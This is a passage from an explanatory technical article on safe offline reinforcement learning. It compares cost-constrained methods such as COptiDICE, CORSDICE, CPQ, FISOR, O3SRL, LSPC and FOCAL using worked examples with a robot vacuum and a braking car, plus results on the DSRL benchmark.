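The sum on the left of the second condition is over the actions a′, and p₀ is the distribution of starting states. Without the penalty D, this is the standard linear program for a constrained Markov decision process. It is linear because the unknown frequencies appear in the objective and conditions only multiplied by fixed numbers and added together. The limit here is the per-step share, (1 − γ)κ.

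The second condition, the flow constraint, requires the time a policy spends in a state to equal its starts there plus its arrivals. Suppose a robot starts in the hall and all the dirt is in the living room, one step away. Without this constraint, the best solution would put the robot in the living room 100% of the time, which is impossible. With γ = 0.9, the constraint assigns at least 10% of the time to the hall, so the robot can spend at most 90% in the living room, by driving straight there and staying.

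The penalty D keeps the new frequencies near those in the data. It is the average of f(w) over the data, where f is a convex function that is zero at w = 1. In small problems, Lee and colleagues use f(w) = ½(w − 1)². For the flat, D is then 0.425, and the landing contributes 0.16 of that although it makes up only 2% of the data. BCQ, BEAR and CQL compare actions within a state, but this penalty also depends on how often the policy reaches the state.

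### From the constraints to a policy

The program still contains the unknown transition probabilities p(s′|s, a). Lee and colleagues remove them by attaching a multiplier λ to the cost limit and a multiplier ν(s) to the flow constraint of each state. (This ν depends only on the state, unlike the one in DualDICE.) Writing d as w × d_data and rearranging gives:

E_data[w(s, a) e(s, a) − α f(w(s, a))] + (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀)] + λ × limit

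e(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ c(s, a) + γ E[ν(s′)] − ν(s)

The solution maximises this expression over w and minimises it over ν and λ. The multiplier ν(s) acts like the value of a state, so e(s, a) measures how much better an action is than ν(s) implies. Computing e(s, a) requires only the stored next state, whereas the Bellman target of Q-learning also requires the value of a next action.

For given ν and λ, each w can be found separately. Setting the derivative of w e − α f(w) to zero gives f′(w) = e/α. With the f above, and because w can't be negative:

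w(s, a) = max(0, 1 + e(s, a)/α)

With α = 0.5, an advantage of 2 gives a weight of 5, an advantage of 0.25 gives 1.5, and any advantage at or below −0.5 gives 0. These are the three weights in the table. The landing gets the weight of 5 because the reward there is high, so this policy would go there. If ν stays the same, raising λ by 1 lowers the advantage e on the landing from 2 to 1 and the weight from 5 to 3, which reduces the estimated cost from 0.10 to 0.06.

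Substituting this formula for w leaves a single convex minimisation over ν and λ. By contrast, an actor-critic method with a cost limit must train an actor, a critic and a multiplier against one another, which Lee and colleagues consider a major source of instability.

The last step uses weighted behaviour cloning to turn the weights into a policy. Training chooses the policy π that maximises E_data[w(s, a) log π(a|s)], which copies each stored action in proportion to its weight. Suppose that in some state, 5% of the logged actions are braking, with a weight of 5, and 95% are driving on, with a weight of 0.5. Multiplying each share by its weight gives 0.25 and 0.475, so the cloned policy brakes about 34% of the time. For continuous actions, Lee and colleagues use a policy with five peaks, which avoids the averaging problem of IQL's single-peaked policy.

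### An upper estimate of cost

The simplest version of COptiDICE compares E_data[w c] with the cost limit, and its policies often exceeded that limit. Enforcing a cost limit requires accurate estimates, but a search for high reward tends to pick policies whose costs are underestimated, as happened with the cost critics of online agents.

The final version therefore uses a deliberately high cost estimate. It keeps w fixed and finds the mix of stored samples that maximizes the estimated cost. This mix must have a KL divergence of at most ε from the data and still satisfy the flow constraint.

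| Place | Correction w | Share of the data | Share in the worst mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 1.5 | 60% | 56.7% |
| Bedroom | 0 | 38% | 40.3% |
| Landing by the stairs | 5 | 2% | 3% |

The landing's share rises by only one percentage point, but its weight of 5 raises the estimated cost from 0.10 to 0.15. With a limit of 0.12, the plain estimate would pass and the upper estimate would fail, so λ would rise. The KL divergence between these two mixes is about 0.004. (This example applies only one consequence of the flow constraint, which is that the weighted shares must still add up to 100%.)

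Lee and colleagues derive a formula for the worst mix. It multiplies the share of each stored sample by a factor proportional to:

exp( [w(s, a)(c(s, a) + γχ(s′) − χ(s)) + (1 − γ)χ(s₀)] / τ )

Here χ and τ are the multipliers for the flow constraint and the KL limit. The factor is large where the new policy visits often and the samples are costly or lead to costly states. A larger ε allows a smaller τ, which makes the factors more unequal and the estimate more cautious.

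The idea comes from *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which uses it to put a confidence interval around a policy's value. The usual alternative, the bootstrap, resamples the data many times and repeats the whole estimation each time. CoinDICE solves only two optimisation problems, one for each end of the interval. Dai and colleagues prove that if ε is 3.84 divided by the number of samples, the probability that the interval contains the true value approaches 95% as the data grow. The proof assumes independent samples and a unique solution.

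In 200 trials each on a two-armed bandit and two small grid worlds, CoinDICE's intervals contained the true value about as often as intended. They were less reliable on Reacher, a simulated robot-arm task that requires neural networks. Dai and colleagues suspect that training did not fully solve the optimisation problem there. The "true" value on Reacher was also the median estimate of many networks trained on the same data, so an error shared by all the networks would not show up.

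As a shortcut, COptiDICE reuses the w it has already computed, while CoinDICE estimates w again for each reweighting of the data. COptiDICE also treats ε as a setting to tune. Its upper estimate therefore provides a safety margin without a stated confidence level.

### Staying close to a policy that violates the limit

Lee and colleagues first tested COptiDICE on 10,000 randomly generated problems with 50 states and four actions. The reward was in the state hardest to reach. One action always had zero cost, which guaranteed that a safe policy existed, and the others had random costs. The limit on average cost was 0.1. One data-collecting policy had a cost of 0.09, slightly under the limit, and another had a cost of 0.11, slightly over it. Both earned about 90% of the possible improvement in reward over random behaviour. The datasets contained between 10 and 2,000 runs of at most 50 steps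 each.

COptiDICE was tested against three other methods. The first was behaviour cloning. The second estimated the transition probabilities from the data and solved the resulting problem as if those estimates were exact. The third, C-SPIBB, followed the data-collecting policy wherever data were scarce and handled the cost constraint with a Lagrange multiplier.

With the safe data, the second method severely violated the cost limit when it had few runs, because it exploited errors in its estimated probabilities. C-SPIBB and the simple version of COptiDICE improved on the data-collecting policy and kept cost lower, but they did not reliably stay within the limit. The final version of COptiDICE controlled cost much more strictly and earned more reward than the second method and C-SPIBB.

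With the data from the policy at 0.11, all three competitors severely violated the limit. Staying close to the data had protected the agent from errors in its estimates, but now it pulled the agent towards an unsafe policy. Only COptiDICE with the upper estimate generally met the limit, and when it had very few runs to learn from, it gave up some reward to do so. The results were similar with limits from 0.08 to 0.12, and with data that mixed the two policies.

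The second set of tests used four simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The safety constraints applied to the cart's position and the robots' joint speeds or angles, and allowed violations in 10% of steps for the first two tasks and 30% for the others. Lee and colleagues mixed runs from many stages of online training, so the safe runs tended to have low reward and the unsafe runs high reward.

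When 80% of the runs were safe, behaviour cloning generally met the limits but earned little reward. CRR, an offline method without a cost limit, earned much more but was not reliably safe. Adding a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier to CRR lowered its cost below that of cloning on the three walking tasks, but it earned clearly less reward than cloning. The simple version of COptiDICE often violated the limits. The final version was more reliable and earned significantly more reward than cloning.

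Lee and colleagues then reduced the share of safe runs for the two-legged robot from 80% to 50% and 20%, which raised both reward and cost for every method. With 20% safe runs, the simple version of COptiDICE severely violated the cost limit because its penalty kept it near mostly unsafe data. The upper estimate made the final version more robust to this change.

### How semi-gradients lose the state ratios

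COptiDICE and its predecessor OptiDICE, which has no cost limit, performed worse on larger problems. One difficulty is that each training step adjusts both ν terms in e(s, a), γν(s′) and −ν(s), and the two adjustments can work against each other. Later methods therefore use a semi-gradient, which treats the value of the next state as a fixed target, as Q-learning does. Most also replace the starting states in the loss with states from the whole dataset.

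The change greatly improved rewards. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, compared OptiDICE with SemiDICE, a simple semi-gradient version, on nine D4RL datasets of running and hopping robots. SemiDICE averaged 75 and OptiDICE 49. On a Hopper dataset that mixed data from a partly trained policy and an expert, SemiDICE scored 110 and OptiDICE 51.

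But SemiDICE no longer estimates where the policy goes. At the solution, the derivative of the loss with respect to each ν(s) must be zero. In OptiDICE, this condition is the flow constraint:

starts in s + discounted arrivals in s − time spent in s = 0

The arrivals come from the ν(s′) part of e. A semi-gradient ignores that part, and the dataset's states replace the starting states, so the condition becomes:

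time spent in s in the data − time spent in s under the new policy = 0

The solution therefore assumes that the new policy visits every state exactly as often as the data do. Dividing by the state's share of the data gives the result that Kim and colleagues prove:

Σ π_data(a|s) w(s, a) = 1, summed over the actions, for every state s

These weights are action ratios, π(a|s) / π_data(a|s). They measure how much more often the new policy takes an action in a given state, but not how much more often it reaches that state.

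In the flat, the true correction for the landing is 5, which gives a cost of 0.10. Action ratios average to one on the landing, as they do everywhere, so the estimated cost is 0.02 × 1 × 1 = 0.02. The new policy reaches the landing more often because of a turn it makes in the living room. That turn has a high action ratio, but the cost in the living room is zero, so the ratio has no effect on the estimate.

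When cost depends only on the state, as in this example, weighting by action ratios gives the average cost of the data, whatever the new policy does. With a limit of 0.05, the estimate stays at 0.02, so λ falls to zero and the agent ignores cost, although its true cost is twice the limit. With a limit of 0.01, the estimate stays above the limit even for a perfectly safe policy, so λ keeps rising. Kim and colleagues report that a constrained version of SemiDICE completely fails to satisfy the cost limit.

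Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) independently reached the same result in *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning*. They also argue that action ratios can harm the policy itself. Cloning with these weights still copies actions in states that a good policy would never enter, and a neural network may generalize those bad actions to similar states. The risk is greatest when most of the data are poor.

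Kim and colleagues see an advantage in the same property. Because action ratios average to one in every state, the policy always has something to copy. OptiDICE, by contrast, can assign zero weight to every action in a state, as it would in the bedroom of the example. Weighted cloning then learns nothing about the bedroom, and the robot's behaviour is undefined if it ends up there. This difference matters for safety because robots do stray from their planned routes. Action ratios can therefore remain useful for cloning, as long as something else estimates the cost.

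### CORSDICE

CORSDICE, the method of Kim and colleagues, keeps the action ratios from SemiDICE and adds a second calculation that recovers the missing state ratios, w(s) = d(s) / d_data(s). The full correction is their product:

w(s, a) = w(s) × w(a|s)

The flow constraint determines the state ratios once the action ratios are known. Suppose the vacuum cleaner can reach the landing only by one particular turn from the living room, and always leaves after one step. The new policy spends 1.5 times as much time in the living room as the logged robot did and, once there, makes that turn 3.33 times as often. The state ratio for the landing is therefore 1.5 × 3.33 = 5, and the estimated cost is again 0.10.

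When a problem has too many states to solve these equations one by one, CORSDICE turns them into a single convex minimisation that it can estimate from stored samples. One step applies a nonlinear function to an average over actions and next states. Applying the function to single samples would bias the result, so CORSDICE first trains a separate network to predict the average. Training then cycles through updating the action ratios for the penalised reward r − λc, updating the state ratios, and adjusting λ with the corrected cost estimate.

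To check the estimates, Kim and colleagues predicted the discounted returns of policies trained with SemiDICE and compared them with the actual returns. The table shows the root-mean-square error.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action ratios alone | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |
| Action and state ratios | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |

Recovering the state ratios reduced the error by 70% to 92%. Kim and colleagues attribute the advantage over DualDICE to in-sample learning, because DualDICE must evaluate next actions that may be missing from the data. The test covered only reward estimates, but cost estimates use the same weights.

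They then tested CORSDICE on the 38 tasks of DSRL, a benchmark that mixes safe and unsafe runs. A normalised cost of at most 1 counts as safe.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium: reward | Cost | BulletSafetyGym: reward | Cost | MetaDrive: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all runs | 0.47 | 2.36 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Cloning safe runs | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
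| COptiDICE | 0.48 | 1.78 | 0.59 | 1.47 | 0.73 | 1.58 |
| CORSDICE | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

CORSDICE met the safety limit on all 38 tasks, while COptiDICE exceeded it on 25. COptiDICE's upper estimate therefore did not keep it within the limit on this benchmark as it had in the original tests. Cloning only the safe runs again did well, meeting the limit on 30 tasks, but CORSDICE earned more reward in all three simulators, with the largest gain in MetaDrive.

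The perfect safety record depends partly on how Kim and colleagues selected their results. For each task, they tried several values of α and reported the highest reward among the safe agents, or the least unsafe agent if none was safe. All the methods had the same tuning budget, so the comparison is fair. But choosing α this way requires running candidate policies in the simulator. Someone with only a log would have to choose α without those runs, and might end up with a policy that breaks the limit.

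Kim and colleagues also approximate the cost limit, converting DSRL's limit on the undiscounted sum of costs into a discounted one by assuming that every step has the same cost. If violations tend to come late, discounting makes the estimated cost too low.

D-CORSDICE, a version with a more expressive diffusion policy, was tested on 26 of the tasks under stricter limits of 5 or 10 violations per episode. It was safe on all 26, and the only other method in that comparison to do the same was FISOR, which keeps the agent in feasible states.

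Chemingui and colleagues avoid the separate cost estimate. Their method, O3SRL, chooses λ from a few fixed values using a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which learns which value works best. After each choice, O3SRL briefly trains an ordinary offline learner on the reward with the matching cost penalty. Two values of λ were enough for good results, and using more than five added little. O3SRL relies on the learner's value estimates, so poor data can still cause errors.

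### Places the data never visited

All these methods divide by the data distribution, so the data must include everything the policy will do. Nachum and colleagues assume that wherever d(s, a) is above zero, d_data(s, a) is too, and that the ratio between them has a finite upper bound. If the new policy spends 10% of its time on a landing that never appears in the log, the correction is 0.10 / 0, which is undefined, and the weighted average leaves the landing out.

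Lee and colleagues explain that when coverage is incomplete, COptiDICE solves a smaller problem that contains only the stored states and actions. In theory, the solution never leaves them. But the robot runs a neural network that imitates this solution, and small imitation errors can carry the robot into states outside the log. *Dual RL* (2023) points out a related weakness of weighted cloning, which cannot train the policy in states the data do not cover, even if the best policy would go there.

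Data that cover few actions also leave less room for improvement. In one variation of the random problems, the data-collecting policy always took the zero-cost action. The data were perfectly safe, but no offline method could improve on them because they contained only one action for each state. When the data contained two or three, the methods found better policies.

The upper estimate does not help with missing hazards either, because it only changes how much each stored sample counts. If the 2% of steps on the landing are missing from the log, every remaining step has a cost of zero, so the plain and upper estimates are both zero, however large ε is. With any positive limit, λ then falls to zero, and COptiDICE maximises reward without accounting for the stairs.

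## Fixed data with recorded violations: CPQ and FISOR

If the log includes some violations, such as falls down the stairs, an offline agent can learn what led up to them. CPQ (constraints penalised Q-learning) uses the recorded costs to rule out individual actions. FISOR (feasibility-guided safe offline reinforcement learning) also uses them to find the states in which it is already too late to prevent a violation.

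### How CPQ filters the reward

Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, begin with the obvious approach of limiting both the policy's estimated cost and how far it may move from the data. These two limits can conflict. If half the logged actions are unsafe, a policy that matches the data is unsafe too. Removing the unsafe runs resolves the conflict but also removes high-reward steps that a safe policy could have used.

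CPQ drops the closeness limit and treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. Writing Qr for the reward critic and Qc for the cost critic, it trains Qc with this loss:

loss = average (Qc − target)² − α × average Qc over unfamiliar actions

The first part of CPQ's cost loss fits the recorded costs, and the second raises the cost estimates for unfamiliar actions. To find unfamiliar actions, CPQ samples actions from the current policy and passes them through a variational autoencoder trained on the logged actions. The encoder maps familiar actions to codes close to a standard normal distribution, so CPQ flags any action whose code is too far from that distribution. The second part's weight, α, stops rising once the estimated cost of the flagged actions exceeds 1.5 times the limit. Reversing the sign of CQL's penalty would raise the cost estimates for every action the policy prefers, including familiar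 ones.

The reward critic then ignores any next action that the cost critic rejects:

reward target = r + γ Qr(s′, a′) if Qc(s′, a′) ≤ limit, otherwise r

Suppose the limit is 10 and the robot vacuum cleaner could take one of three actions in s′:

| Next action | Qr | Qc before the penalty | Qc after the penalty | Value used in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn away | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Drive on | 12 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
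| Unfamiliar swerve | 20 | 3 | 15 | 0 |

The actor applies the same filter, so it learns to turn away. Replacing a rejected value with zero is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. If the robot lost a point for every step until it finished the room, all the true values would be negative, and a rejected action valued at zero would look best.

### How artificial costs reach good actions

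Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The cost was the torque applied to the joints, so the constraint protected the motors. Each dataset held 2 million steps, half from a low-reward policy that met the cost limit of 30 and half from a high-reward policy that exceeded it. CPQ earned more reward than versions of BCQ and BEAR with Lagrange multipliers, and stayed within the limit. The BEAR version needed one multiplier for cost and another for closeness to the data. The two multipliers rose alternately, and their penalties outweighed the reward.

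CPQ's costs were sometimes well below the limit, because the autoencoder had flagged some familiar actions as unfamiliar. The artificial costs can also spread from correctly flagged actions, because raising a neural network's estimate for one action tends to raise it for similar actions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this distorts the cost critic near the edge of the data. Training the policy on Qr − λQc with this critic did not work well, so they used the yes-or-no filter instead.

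The Bellman target also spreads the artificial costs to earlier actions. Suppose turning away leads to a corridor where the current policy would choose an unfamiliar action with an artificial cost of 15. The cost target for turning away is then 0 + 0.99 × 15 = 14.85, which is above the limit of 10. CPQ rejects the turn, even if every logged robot that made it finished without an accident.

Later tests on the DSRL benchmark were much less favourable. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) ran CPQ on 26 tasks with strict limits of 10 violations per episode for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two simulators. CPQ met the limit on 13 tasks, but its reward on those tasks never exceeded 0.08, on a scale where 0 is the lowest return in the data. On all nine driving tasks its reward was below zero, so its return was lower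 than that of any logged run. On CarButton1, it committed 40 times the permitted number of violations. CPQ can therefore fail either by rejecting nearly all actions or by accepting dangerous ones.

### When zero cost is already too late

Suppose a car is 10 m from a wall and moving at 15 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by 8 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is:

15² / (2 × 8) = 14.1 m

If the car can't steer around the wall, it will hit the wall at about 8 m/s even with full braking. Its current cost is zero because it hasn't touched anything yet.

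FISOR, the method of Zheng and colleagues, identifies such states with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory. It starts from a function h(s) that is positive when a state violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. For the car, h can be the distance by which it has passed the wall, which is −10 m at the start. If the wall were a painted line that the car could cross, the car would stop 4.1 m past it under full braking, so the worst violation, the highest value of h, would be 4.1 m. At 10 m/s, the car would need only 6.25 m to stop, and the highest h would be −3.75 m.

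The feasibility value of a state is the best result that any policy can achieve by this measure:

V_h(s) = minimum over policies of the highest h from s onwards

A state is feasible if V_h(s) is zero or less, and the feasible set contains all such states. At 10 m from the wall, it includes every speed up to 12.6 m/s.

Setting the limit on expected cost to zero would define the same set in theory, but that limit is hard to use with a learned critic. Expected cost is never negative, so a safe state has a value of exactly zero and even a tiny overestimate makes it look unsafe. V_h is negative in safe states, so a value of −3.75 m would stay negative even with an error of 3 m.

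### The feasibility recursion

The feasibility value has its own version of the Bellman equation, which takes a maximum where the usual equation adds:

Q_h(s, a) = max{h(s), V_h(s′)}, where V_h(s′) = min Q_h(s′, a′) over the actions a′

After half a second of full braking, the car is 3.5 m from the wall at 11 m/s and needs 7.6 m to stop, so V_h(s′) is still 4.1. If it coasts for that half-second instead, it is 2.5 m away at 15 m/s, and V_h(s′) is 11.6. The value of the original state is the lower of the two, 4.1.

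In practice FISOR uses a discounted version, which guarantees that repeated updates converge:

Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), V_h(s′)}

DSRL records costs but no distances to danger, so h has to come from the costs. Following FISOR, Keswani and colleagues set h to −1 for a step without cost and 25 for a step with one. If a violation is unavoidable in k steps, the recursion gives the present state a value of 26γᵏ − 1. With γ = 0.99, this value is positive, which signals danger, up to about 325 steps before the violation. If h were 1 instead of 25 in unsafe states, it would be positive only up to 69 steps before.

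The minimum over a′ could again select an action that isn't in the log and that the critic wrongly rates as safe. FISOR therefore uses IQL's expectile regression in reverse to estimate the low end of the logged actions' values. With the standard setting of 0.9, this makes the boundary cautious. Suppose braking near the stairs has a value of −1 and driving on has 25. If the log contains both equally often, the estimate is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 25 = 1.6, so the state counts as infeasible although braking is safe. The estimate would fall to zero only if braking made up about 74% of the logged actions.

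### Separate objectives inside and outside the set

In a feasible state, FISOR maximises reward among the actions that keep the agent in the feasible set. In an infeasible state, it ignores reward and minimises the worst future violation. For the car at 15 m/s, that means full braking, since hitting the wall at 8 m/s is better than hitting it at 15 m/s.

FISOR does this by cloning the logged actions with different weights:

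- In a feasible state, an action's weight is exp(α₁ × reward advantage) if Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0, and zero otherwise.
- In an infeasible state, the weight is exp(−α₂ × [Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s)]).

The reward advantage is the action's value minus the state's value, as in IQL. The method uses no Lagrange multiplier, and neither critic depends on the policy during training, so errors in the policy can't affect the value estimates.

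This separation has a drawback because FISOR trains its reward critic with ordinary IQL, which ignores safety. A route can therefore have a high value because reckless drivers in the log received high rewards at the end of it. FISOR would follow that route but not take the unsafe last step, so it would miss the reward that made the route attractive. CPQ avoids this particular error by filtering the reward target.

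The finished policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action in several steps. During training, it learns to predict the noise that was added to a logged action. FISOR multiplies the error on each prediction by the action's weight. Zheng and colleagues prove that the ideal solution then samples actions in exactly the weighted proportions. Unlike IQL's original policy, a diffusion model can represent an action distribution with several separate peaks. To act, FISOR samples 16 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest Q_h.

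### FISOR on DSRL

The table shows average reward and normalised cost in the tests by Zheng and colleagues.

| Simulator | CPQ: reward | Cost | COptiDICE: reward | Cost | FISOR: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | 0.02 | 10.58 | 0.29 | 5.94 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| BulletSafetyGym (8 tasks) | 0.32 | 5.28 | 0.55 | 7.64 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 10.26 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

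FISOR met the limit on all 26 tasks with a single set of settings, and no other method in the comparison did. It also had the highest reward among the safe methods on most tasks. But FISOR is designed to prevent every violation, and it came close to that on only some tasks, with an average cost that rounded to zero on seven of the 26. On CarPush2, its normalised cost was 0.89, or about nine violations per episode.

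Zheng and colleagues also tested FISOR with one part removed at a time. Replacing the feasibility value with an ordinary cost value made the estimated infeasible region much too large. Reward fell from 0.73 to −0.33 on CarRun and from 0.30 to −0.11 on DroneRun, where cost also rose from 0.55 to 5.12.

Removing the objective for infeasible states was just as harmful. It pushed the cost above the limit on five of six navigation tasks, and on CarGoal2 the cost rose from 0.33 to 5.46. Without this objective, the agent never learns how to recover when a small error puts it in an infeasible state. Replacing the diffusion model with a single-peaked Gaussian policy also pushed the cost above the limit on five of the six tasks.

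### The case for a minimax method

Chemingui and colleagues argue that FISOR sacrifices too much reward for safety, but they consider Lagrangian methods too unstable to be a good alternative. In their tests on eight BulletSafetyGym tasks with a cost limit of 5, BEAR with a Lagrange multiplier exceeded the limit on seven, with costs 7 to 30 times the limit. On the eighth, it stayed within the limit but earned almost no reward.

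O3SRL, the method Chemingui and colleagues propose, keeps the multiplier but treats the problem as a game. One side chooses the policy to maximise the penalised objective E[R] − λ(E[C] − κ), and the other chooses λ to minimise it. They prove that alternating between an offline learner and a suitable rule for choosing λ approaches the solution of this game, up to the learner's error. The proof applies to the average of all the policies produced along the way. The practical version chooses λ with a bandit algorithm, trains for only 10 updates between choices and keeps just the last policy, so the theorem does not cover it.

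| Task | FISOR: reward | Cost | O3SRL: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.09 | 1.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| CarRun | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| DroneRun | 0.31 | 2.52 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| AntRun | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| BallCircle | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| CarCircle | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| DroneCircle | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| AntCircle | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

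O3SRL was safe on all eight tasks, and its average reward was 0.51, compared with 0.37 for FISOR. FISOR broke the limit on BallRun and DroneRun, where its original paper had reported costs of 0.00 and 0.55. CPQ's results changed even more, with a CarRun cost of 10.49 in the FISOR paper and 0.20 in this comparison. With only three training runs per method, a safe score in one paper is weak evidence that the next training run will be safe.

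On seven additional Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 10, O3SRL met the limit on six and FISOR on four. FISOR's worst results were on the two PointCircle tasks, where its costs were 15 and 18 times the limit. O3SRL exceeded the limit only on PointCircle1, where its cost was 1.31 times the limit.

O3SRL's results depend on the highest value that λ may take. With a maximum of 2, its cost on DroneCircle was 13.32. A maximum of 5 reduced this to 0.23, and a maximum of 10 reduced it to zero but cut reward from 0.49 to 0.37. As with α in CORSDICE, someone with only a log could not test which value works.

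O3SRL has the advantage of an adjustable limit, whereas FISOR always tries to prevent every violation. When the limit on BallRun rose from 5 to 40, O3SRL's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.53. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method adapts to new limits without retraining. The method adds penalties from reward and cost critics to a model that predicts actions from past sequences, and it outperformed earlier methods across the 38 DSRL tasks.

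### LSPC: reward within a set of low-cost actions

*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) returns to expected cost but changes how the policy searches for reward. Its method, LSPC, trains a variational autoencoder on the logged actions, giving low-cost actions more weight. Codes near the centre of the autoencoder's latent space then tend to decode into common, low-cost actions. A second network learns which code gives the highest reward within a small box around the centre, and enlarging the box allows more reward but also more risk.

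LSPC was safe on all 28 tasks in the comparison when results were averaged over three cost limits per task. It earned a higher average reward than FISOR on MetaDrive (0.72 vs. 0.36), Safety-Gymnasium (0.40 vs. 0.30), and BulletSafetyGym (0.54 vs. 0.39). Its costs were higher than FISOR's but well below the limits.

This advantage partly disappears under strict limits. Keswani and colleagues tested LSPC with cost limits of 10 and 5, and LSPC exceeded those limits on 11 of 26 tasks. The theory behind LSPC doesn't rule this out. Koirala and colleagues bound how far the policy can exceed its cost limit, but with γ = 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the bound multiplies a measure of policy mismatch by 20,000. The discounted cost of any policy is at most 100, so the bound is useful only if the mismatch is extremely small.

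### Feasibility-aware pessimism

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) combines feasibility with artificial costs like those in CPQ. Its method, FASP, scores each logged action by the largest discounted cost in the steps that followed it. A classifier learns from these scores to recognise dangerous actions. FASP then generates extra actions with an autoencoder and changes them slightly. For those that look dangerous or unfamiliar, it raises the cost estimates and lowers the reward estimates.

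The score is easy to compute, but it measures what the logged driver did next, whereas FISOR's value estimates what a better driver could have done. Suppose a car is 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s and coasts for a tenth of a second. It still has 9 m and needs only 6.25 m to stop. If the driver then keeps coasting and crashes, FASP gives that first, harmless action a high danger score. Tao and colleagues also assume that once a violation becomes unavoidable, it occurs within a fixed number of steps.

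Tao and colleagues report that FASP achieves competitive results on multiple DSRL tasks, with the clearest improvement in safety. FASP changes both critics for the actions it generates, so its penalties could spread to good actions in the same way as CPQ's.

### Latent feasibility guidance

FOCAL, the method of Keswani and colleagues, keeps FISOR's feasibility critic and replaces the policy. FISOR's weights grow exponentially with the estimated advantage, so a small error in the estimate can change them a lot. FOCAL instead starts from the logged action and moves it a limited distance in the direction that improves a critic's estimate. It uses the reward critic in feasible states and the feasibility critic in infeasible ones.

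FOCAL generates actions with an autoencoder and samples less widely as the state nears the boundary of the feasible set. It draws the autoencoder's codes with a standard deviation of −V_h(s), kept between 0.1 and 1. At the boundary the standard deviation is 0.1, which keeps the agent to its most typical actions. FOCAL samples 16 candidates and takes the one with the highest estimated reward among those with Q_h ≤ 0. FISOR instead takes the candidate with the lowest Q_h even when many are safe, which may explain part of its low reward.

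The table gives the averages under the strict limits.

| Simulator | FISOR: reward | Cost | LSPC: reward | Cost | FOCAL: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 1.29 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| BulletSafetyGym (8 tasks) | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

FOCAL and FISOR were both safe on all 26 tasks. FOCAL earned about 40% more reward in the first two simulators, but on MetaDrive it earned slightly less and its safety cost was nearly three times as high. FOCAL was also much faster, because its autoencoder produces an action in one pass. Running 1,000 steps of a walking task took 1.43 seconds with FOCAL and about 18 with FISOR, which matters for a robot that must react quickly.

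Keswani and colleagues also checked how often the feasibility critic was wrong. On three tasks where violations occurred, they looked at every step that coincided with or preceded a violation in the same episode. The critic had rated the chosen action feasible in 12.5% to 25.7% of these steps. Some of those ratings may have been correct, since a later mistake could have caused the violation. Across five tasks, the critic also rated 9% to 32% of the actions in safe steps infeasible.

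In a last experiment, Keswani and colleagues reduced the number of violations in the data by keeping only the 20% of runs with the lowest cost, then retrained FOCAL on three speed-limit tasks. It had no violations, but its reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on Ant and from 0.83 to 0.27 on Hopper, and hardly changed on HalfCheetah. The runs kept for training still contained 10 to 19 violations each on average. Runs with no violations made up less than 3% of the original data, too few to train on. If a log contained no violations, h would be −1 at every step, and both FISOR and FOCAL would learn that every state in it is feasible.

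## Imitating selected trajectories: the Constrained Decision Transformer and certified curation

CPQ and FISOR rely on critics, and errors in those critics can make a policy unsafe or useless. Cloning only the safe runs in the log needs no critic and did well on DSRL, but it ignores the unsafe runs entirely and fixes the cost limit before training. Other methods also imitate stored runs, but they either condition the policy on reward and cost targets or change the dataset it copies.

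### The Constrained Decision Transformer

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to predict actions. Their method, CDT, extends the Decision Transformer, which takes a desired reward as an input. CDT adds a cost budget, so before each action it receives:

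- the reward it should still earn in this run
- the cost it may still incur
- the states and actions of the last few steps (ten in the experiments)

During training, both targets come from the log. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner collected 60 units of dirt in one run, with 8 violations. The targets for the first step are 60 and 8. If the robot had collected 25 units with 3 violations by the halfway point, the targets there are 35 and 5. The network learns to predict the action the robot took next. This is behaviour cloning with two extra inputs, and it needs no Bellman target.

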